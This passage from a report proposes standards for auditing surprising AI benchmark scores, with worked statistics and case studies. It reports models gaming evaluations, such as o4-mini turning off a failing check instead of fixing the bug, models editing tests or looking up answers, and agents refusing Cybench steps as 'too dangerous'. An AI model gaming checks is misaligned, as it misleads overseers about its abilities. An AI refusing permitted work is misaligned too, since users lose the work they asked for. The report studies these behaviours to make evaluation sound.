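A perfect score is also less suspicious on ARC-AGI-3 than on a benchmark with many broken questions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people beat each game with the same information that the AI models get. So none of the games is impossible, unlike the larger river crossings in Apple's puzzle tests.

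The AI critic Gary Marcus accepted that Astra looked like a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he said the key question was how robust its ability was, and he predicted many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. He was questioning how far the result generalizes, which people can dispute even if they all accept the score.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Sometimes only part of a claim holds up. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Readers had some reason to doubt this, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable it is.

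Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

An evaluator can verify that a model exploited a flaw by running the attack. A long list of newly found flaws is harder to interpret, because an older model might have found many of them with the same budget, and some might be too minor to matter. To measure the gain over the older model, an evaluator would need to run both models on the same software with equal effort.

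### How progress changes the prior

*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett, *Scientific American*, August 12, 2026) correctly reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. In October, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (*Quanta Magazine*, 2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker version, which human experts had worked through. Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis 100 days after Howlett's article. After decades of false claims and an accurate correction that summer, readers had good reason to dismiss it.

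In the earlier example with real leaps, the chance that a 15-point gain was an artifact depended on how common such leaps were. The table varies only the share of real leaps and keeps the other assumptions, including faults in 2% of records.

| Share of sound records that are real leaps | Chance that a 15-point gain is an artifact |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 9% |

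Someone who rejects every 15-point gain would be right 95% of the time in the first row but only 9% of the time in the last, even though faults are no rarer there. An evaluator who learned this rule when real leaps were rare could go on rejecting true results for years, especially if nobody rechecked them.

We don't know what share of extreme results hold up. AlphaFold and the Riemann proof are famous partly because they did, so they aren't a representative sample. But large gains have clearly become more common. The winning score in ARC Prize's contest on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. In his introduction to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Buzzard wrote that in 2024 he would probably not have believed what is now routine.

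Faults may be becoming more common too, since more capable models can find new ways to cheat. If the share of faulty records rises from 2% to 10% while real leaps make up 20% of the sound ones, the chance that a result at 15 points is an artifact goes back up from 9% to 36%. Fast progress is therefore a reason to stop dismissing extreme scores automatically, but not a reason to accept them without a check.

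With a strong enough check, the prior hardly matters. Suppose a skeptic gives a claimed proof a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, and an optimist gives it 1 in 10. Suppose also that the check accepts every true proof and only one false proof in a million. If the proof passes, the skeptic should be about 99% sure it is correct, and the optimist almost certain. If the check instead accepts one false proof in 20, the skeptic should put the chance at 0.2% after a pass, and the optimist at 69%.

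## Auditing standards for surprising scores

An evaluator with a surprising score has to decide whether to check it, which checks to run and what to publish afterward. Existing guidance covers only some of these decisions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains how to set up, run and debug automated tests but not how to interpret the results. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also drafted guidelines, which its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as preliminary and voluntary.

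The standard proposed below combines existing practices into one procedure and adds rules where they leave gaps.

| Part of the standard | Established practice | New proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Planning the analysis in advance, and investigating scores that differ from published ones | A forecast range, fixed before the test, that triggers an audit in either direction |
| Checks | Each of the seven checks below | A fixed order, with the first four completed even after one finds a fault |
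| Strength of evidence | Stronger proof for larger claims, as demographers require for extreme ages | The same rule for AI scores |
| Verdicts | Corrections and retractions | Four defined verdicts |
| Comparison sample | Reading some transcripts at random | Auditing some ordinary scores at random |

### Triggers

Before a test, the evaluator writes down a range that should contain the score 95% of the time, and audits any score outside it, high or low. If the forecasts are good, about one ordinary score in 20 will trigger an audit, so an evaluator who reports 40 scores for a new model should expect about two false alarms. If many more scores fall outside their ranges, the ranges may be too narrow or progress may have sped up. The evaluator can then widen the ranges for future tests, but not for scores already obtained.

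Unless the rule for auditing scores is fixed in advance, choosing which ones to audit can itself introduce selection bias. A developer will easily find reasons to check its own low scores and its rivals' high ones. The International Network already considers it best practice to agree on the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before starting work on a model.

Some audit triggers don't need a forecast, such as a score that differs from another evaluator's by more than chance would explain, or a reported program speed that exceeds what the hardware allows. For individual results, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading the logs of attempts that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and of cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

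They also describe a surprisingly low score. When models did worse than expected on Cybench, the team read some failed attempts and found that agents had refused key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals, so the team built an AI reviewer to find the rest. An evaluator who looked only at the score could have mistaken these refusals for inability.

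In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used low scores on individual tasks to decide which ones to review. They searched tau-bench's airline tasks for ones that agents almost never solved, or that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. After AI and human review, they judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. Removing those tasks raised the average share that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents had reliably solved only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks.

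But a search that starts from failures will rarely find tasks that are too easy. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, so the corrected score of 40.0% could be too high.

### The seven checks

| Check | What the auditor does | Example of a fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and settings | Confirms the model version, provider, harness and limits | The developer released a different version from the one it tested |
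| 2. Score | Recalculates it from the raw logs | The grader rejected correctly rounded answers |
| 3. Transcripts | Reads both passes and failures | The model copied a published fix |
| 4. Questions | Inspects those that drive the result | A test required a function name that the task never mentioned |
| 5. Prior exposure | Looks for signs that the model had already seen the answers | The model remembered a fix from training |
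| 6. Fresh questions | Reruns the test on new questions of the same kind | The developer published the luckiest of many scores |
| 7. Replication | Has outsiders repeat the test with their own harness | A harness fault affected every run |

The early checks take less work, and the later ones depend on them. For example, reading transcripts is a waste of time if they come from the wrong model. An auditor should still finish the first four checks after finding a fault, because a second fault may have shifted the score in the opposite direction.

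For the first check, the International Network recommends recording the model version, the provider, every setting and the exact version of the test code. The same model can perform worse with a different provider, for instance if that provider stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Settings can also differ without anyone noticing. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the others had posted.

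The second check can also reveal that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug at METR that caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Transcripts can help with the fourth check as well as the third. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), they can show that a grader rejected an answer equivalent to the official one, or that an agent tried to get credit by listing every possible answer.

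### Cheating in NIST's transcripts

NIST's findings about cheating came from CAISI's search of its old transcripts. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice. This applies even if the model didn't understand that it was breaking a rule, because the score is still misleading.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three AI models read each transcript, along with the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case.

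| Benchmark | What models did | Share of runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (NIST's internal version) | Caused the required effect without using the specified weakness | 4.8% |

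These rates are minimums, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. They are also averages over several models. All five cases behind the 0.2% came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so this kind of cheating added about one percentage point to its score and nothing to the others'. In one case, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, but it turned off the check instead.

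CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models whose Cybench results it shows tried to guess an answer at least once, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the harness restores them before scoring. A count of suspicious behavior would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect on scores.

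CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators review transcripts with AI tools and human checks, close loopholes, state the rules clearly, and agree on settings for each benchmark. CAISI now runs coding tests offline. For cybersecurity tests, it lets models install software and visit approved websites, because people doing this work also look things up.

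CAISI's old prompts were too loose on Cybench, where it had not told models that they couldn't look up answers. They were too strict on CVE-Bench, where it had forbidden models to look up any further details of the vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. Clearer rules also led to fewer false alarms from the AI reviewers.

CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected attempts when cheating is rare. If cheating is common, the harness can automatically mark those attempts as failures. The evaluator should choose one method before the test and publish the choice, because the two methods can give very different scores, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

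### Evidence of prior exposure

Finding the answer in a transcript doesn't prove that it affected the result, since the model might have solved the question anyway. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested this with 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered every question three times: with the normal sources, with a statement of the correct answer added, and with that statement changed to give a wrong answer of the same type.

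| Model | Normal sources | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Models scored 19 to 26 points higher when the added statement contained the correct answer than when it contained the wrong one, so their success depended on the statement's content and not just on having an extra source. Part of that difference arose because the wrong answers misled them. The gain over normal sources, 11 to 18 points, is a better measure of how much a leak inflates a score. The leak also erased the larger Qwen model's five-point lead over the smaller one.

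Luo and Peng then split the answer between two sources, so neither was enough alone. Models still did better with the correct answer than with the wrong one. But a detector that looked for a single source matching both the question and the model's answer no longer worked and tended to rate these cases as less suspicious than honest successes. An auditor who searches transcripts for one page containing the answer could miss such a leak.

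The experiment used planted answers, one set of questions and fairly weak models, so it doesn't show how often leaks inflate real scores. The method only works for answers that a model finds during a test, because an auditor can't remove an answer from a finished model's training.

Evidence about training is usually weaker. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmark setups and three ways answers could have reached a model: training, searches during the test, and leaks through the harness. They could not rule out a leak in any of the 27 combinations, but they confirmed one in only four setups, each time through the harness. They treated missing records as unknown rather than as evidence that nothing had leaked.

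They also compared 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with 100 similar bug fixes from the same projects that were not in the benchmark. GPT-4.1 saw only the project's name and the bug report, and had three guesses to name a file that the fix had changed. It succeeded on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for this 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Even a clear gap might only mean that the benchmark's bug reports were easier to understand.

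Based on the interval, a study would need about 350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap. Yang and colleagues discarded about half of their original 199 pairs, mostly because a bug report already named the file. At that rate, all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would yield only about 250 pairs.

A second test, of whether models could reproduce the fixes, failed for a different reason. Human reviewers found five responses that reproduced them, but the automatic scorer had caught only one, so Yang and colleagues drew no conclusion about memorization. Testing models on fresh questions is often a better use of an auditor's time than searching for signs of memorization, because it can show whether the high score persists even if nobody can find out what was in the training data.

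### How much evidence a claim needs

The table shows why a surprising result should have to pass more checks. We assume that each check passes every real result and one in five artifacts, and that the checks' errors are independent.

| Checks passed | 30% chance of an artifact at first | 70% chance at first | 95% chance at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 32% | 79% |
| 2 | 2% | 9% | 43% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2% | 13% |

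Checks that share a weakness provide much less evidence than the table suggests. If the same AI reviewer reads a transcript twice, it may miss the same trick both times, and outsiders who use the developer's harness will repeat its faults.

Under the proposed standard, any score that triggers an audit goes through the first four checks. A claimed record also needs a search for prior exposure and a test on fresh questions. A result that would change a safety decision or overturn what most experts believe needs all seven checks. One very strong check, such as a computer verifying every step of a proof, can replace several weak ones.

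### Four verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The required checks found nothing that would change the score by more than its margin of error | AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 |
| Corrected | Auditors found a fault, measured its effect and published a new score | IQuest-Coder's 81.4%, now 76.2% |
| Unresolved | The evidence can't settle whether the score is sound, or how far it is off | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
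| Withdrawn | The evaluator no longer stands behind the score and has nothing to replace it | The MIT study of AI and materials discovery |

An audit verdict applies to one score under stated conditions. It doesn't show whether anyone meant to deceive, and a withdrawn score doesn't mean the model is weak.

An unresolved verdict should list the missing evidence, and nobody should use the score as a headline figure until someone supplies that evidence. If auditors couldn't leave a case unresolved, they would feel pressure to confirm any score they couldn't disprove. The original score should stay public next to the verdict, so readers can see what changed and reopen the case if new evidence appears.

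### Why ordinary scores need audits too

An evaluator who audits only surprising scores will miss any artifacts among ordinary ones. For example, audits of the 50 most surprising scores out of 1,000 might find that 20 (40%) are artifacts, while the ordinary scores would appear to have no problems. If the evaluator also audited a random 95 of the other 950 scores and found four artifacts, the estimate for all 950 would be 40. An estimated two thirds of all artifacts would then be among ordinary scores. With only four cases, the true number among ordinary scores could be anywhere from about 10 to 100, but without the random sample the evaluator couldn't estimate it.

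Auditing only surprisingly high scores, or only surprisingly low ones, also biases averages. If five of 100 scores are 20 points too high and five are 20 points too low, the average is correct. Fixing only the high ones makes it one point too low.

The same problem can arise within a single benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts by agents that operate websites and desktop software. All had been scored as failures, but 23 of those verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had succeeded but the scoring software rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was broken. For example, one task was to find the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

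Dong and colleagues note that they can't tell from their sample how many passes were wrong. An agent that passes 400 of 1,000 tasks has 600 recorded failures. If 10.7% of those (16 in 150) were really successes, its true score would be about 46%. But if 16% of its passes were also wrong, the errors would cancel out and its true score would be 40%. Yao and colleagues, who audited only passes on coding benchmarks, rejected 34.4% of them. At that rate, the agent's true score would be about 33%. An auditor has to sample both passes and failures to know even whether the score is too high or too low.

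The sample doesn't have to be large. To test the scorer, Yang and colleagues read every suspicious response from one model and 20 of the 61 that looked ordinary, counting each of those 20 as about three responses so that they represented all 61. This let them study the suspicious cases closely without treating them as typical.

### Cost, secrecy and conflicts of interest

Testing two models on 400 tasks produces 800 transcripts, which would take 200 hours to read at 15 minutes each. Kirgis and colleagues argue that having an AI review transcripts is usually cheaper than running more tests, because an agent has to process its growing record at every step while a reviewer reads it only a few times. The International Network considers it an open question what evaluators with little money should do first. A reasonable start is to read the transcripts from tasks where the two models' results differ,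 plus a small random sample of the rest.

Keeping a test set secret prevents leaks, but it also keeps outsiders from finding wrong answers in the key. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative part of a test and keeping the rest private. Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving independent evaluators controlled access to the transcripts. NIST now runs a program that tests models on data their developers can't see, starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). ARC Prize keeps its scored tasks hidden but publishes replays of some runs. For a secret test, the proposed standard requires giving at least one outside reviewer full access to the questions and answers, and publishing questions once they are retired.

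Auditors may also benefit from a particular verdict. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified when a rival held the record, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on Sol. Auditors should disclose who pays them and set the criteria for each verdict before they start. The developer should be able to correct factual errors but not block publication.

Hiding the models' names from reviewers also helps, though a model's writing style may still identify it. Dubois and colleagues add that human reviewers shouldn't know what an AI reviewer concluded or what result the researchers expect. In Yang and colleagues' study, the human reviewers knew which responses the scorer had flagged, and the team acknowledges that this may have influenced the reviewers.

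According to Dubois and colleagues, AI judges can favor longer answers and the work of similar models, and they sometimes describe things that aren't in the transcript. Dong and colleagues used two AI judges to review 150 attempts, and the judges disagreed on 74 of them, either about whether the agent had failed or about why. People reviewed all 74, plus 30 of the 76 on which the judges agreed. The other 46 verdicts rest on the AI judges alone, and both could have made the same mistake.

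When cheating is rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the reviewer is accurate, so people need to check the flags before anyone changes a score. They also need to read some unflagged transcripts to estimate how many cases the reviewer missed.

### A worked audit of a 15-point jump

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests two models on 400 coding tasks, with one attempt at each. The older model passes 240 (60%) and the new one passes 300 (75%). Before the test, the evaluator predicted a change between −3 and +9 points, so the 15-point gain triggers an audit.

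The auditors first find that the new model was allowed to write twice as much as the old one. When they rerun the old model with the higher limit, it passes 248 tasks. Recalculating the scores from the logs does not change them.

The new model now passes 72 tasks that the old one fails, and the old one passes 20 that the new one fails. The auditors read both models' transcripts for all 92 tasks and find that the new model downloaded the published fix in 14 of the 72. They also find that tests rejected correct code from the old model on three tasks and from the new model on four.

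The models had the same result on the other 308 tasks. The auditors read a random sample of 40 and find one more downloaded fix and one more faulty test, so they screen the rest with an AI reviewer and confirm its flags by hand. In all, they find six downloaded fixes among the 308 tasks, and seven tasks with faulty tests that both models had failed. After they repair the tests, the old model's code passes five of the seven and the new model's passes six.

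The auditors then block internet access and rerun the 20 tasks on which the new model had downloaded a fix. The model solves six of them on its own.

| Stage of the audit | Old model | New model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 240 (60%) | 300 (75%) | 15 points |
| Same output limit | 248 (62%) | 300 (75%) | 13 points |
| Downloaded fixes replaced by offline reruns | 248 (62%) | 286 (71.5%) | 9.5 points |
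| Faulty tests repaired | 256 (64%) | 296 (74%) | 10 points |

The new model's score is only one point lower after the audit, mostly because two kinds of error nearly canceled out. Auditors who examined only its passes would have arrived at a score of 71.5%.

Next, the auditors check whether the new model may have seen the fixes during training. It leads by 11 points (76% to 65%) on the 300 tasks whose fixes were public before its training ended, and by 7 points (68% to 61%) on the 100 newer tasks. The four-point difference between these leads has a standard error of about five points, so it doesn't show whether the new model memorized any fixes.

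Because the gain would be a record, the evaluator pays for 300 new tasks. The old model passes 186 (62%) and the new one 213 (71%). The models' results differ on 69 of the tasks, which gives the nine-point gap a 95% interval of about 4 to 14 points. That interval excludes both zero and the original 15 points. An outside team then runs the new tasks with its own harness and finds an eight-point gap.

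The verdict is "corrected". The evaluator replaces the 15-point gain with the 10-point gain on the repaired benchmark and reports the 9-point gain on new tasks beside it. Without the new tasks, the verdict would have been "unresolved", because the evaluator couldn't determine from the search for prior exposure how much of the remaining gap came from memorization.
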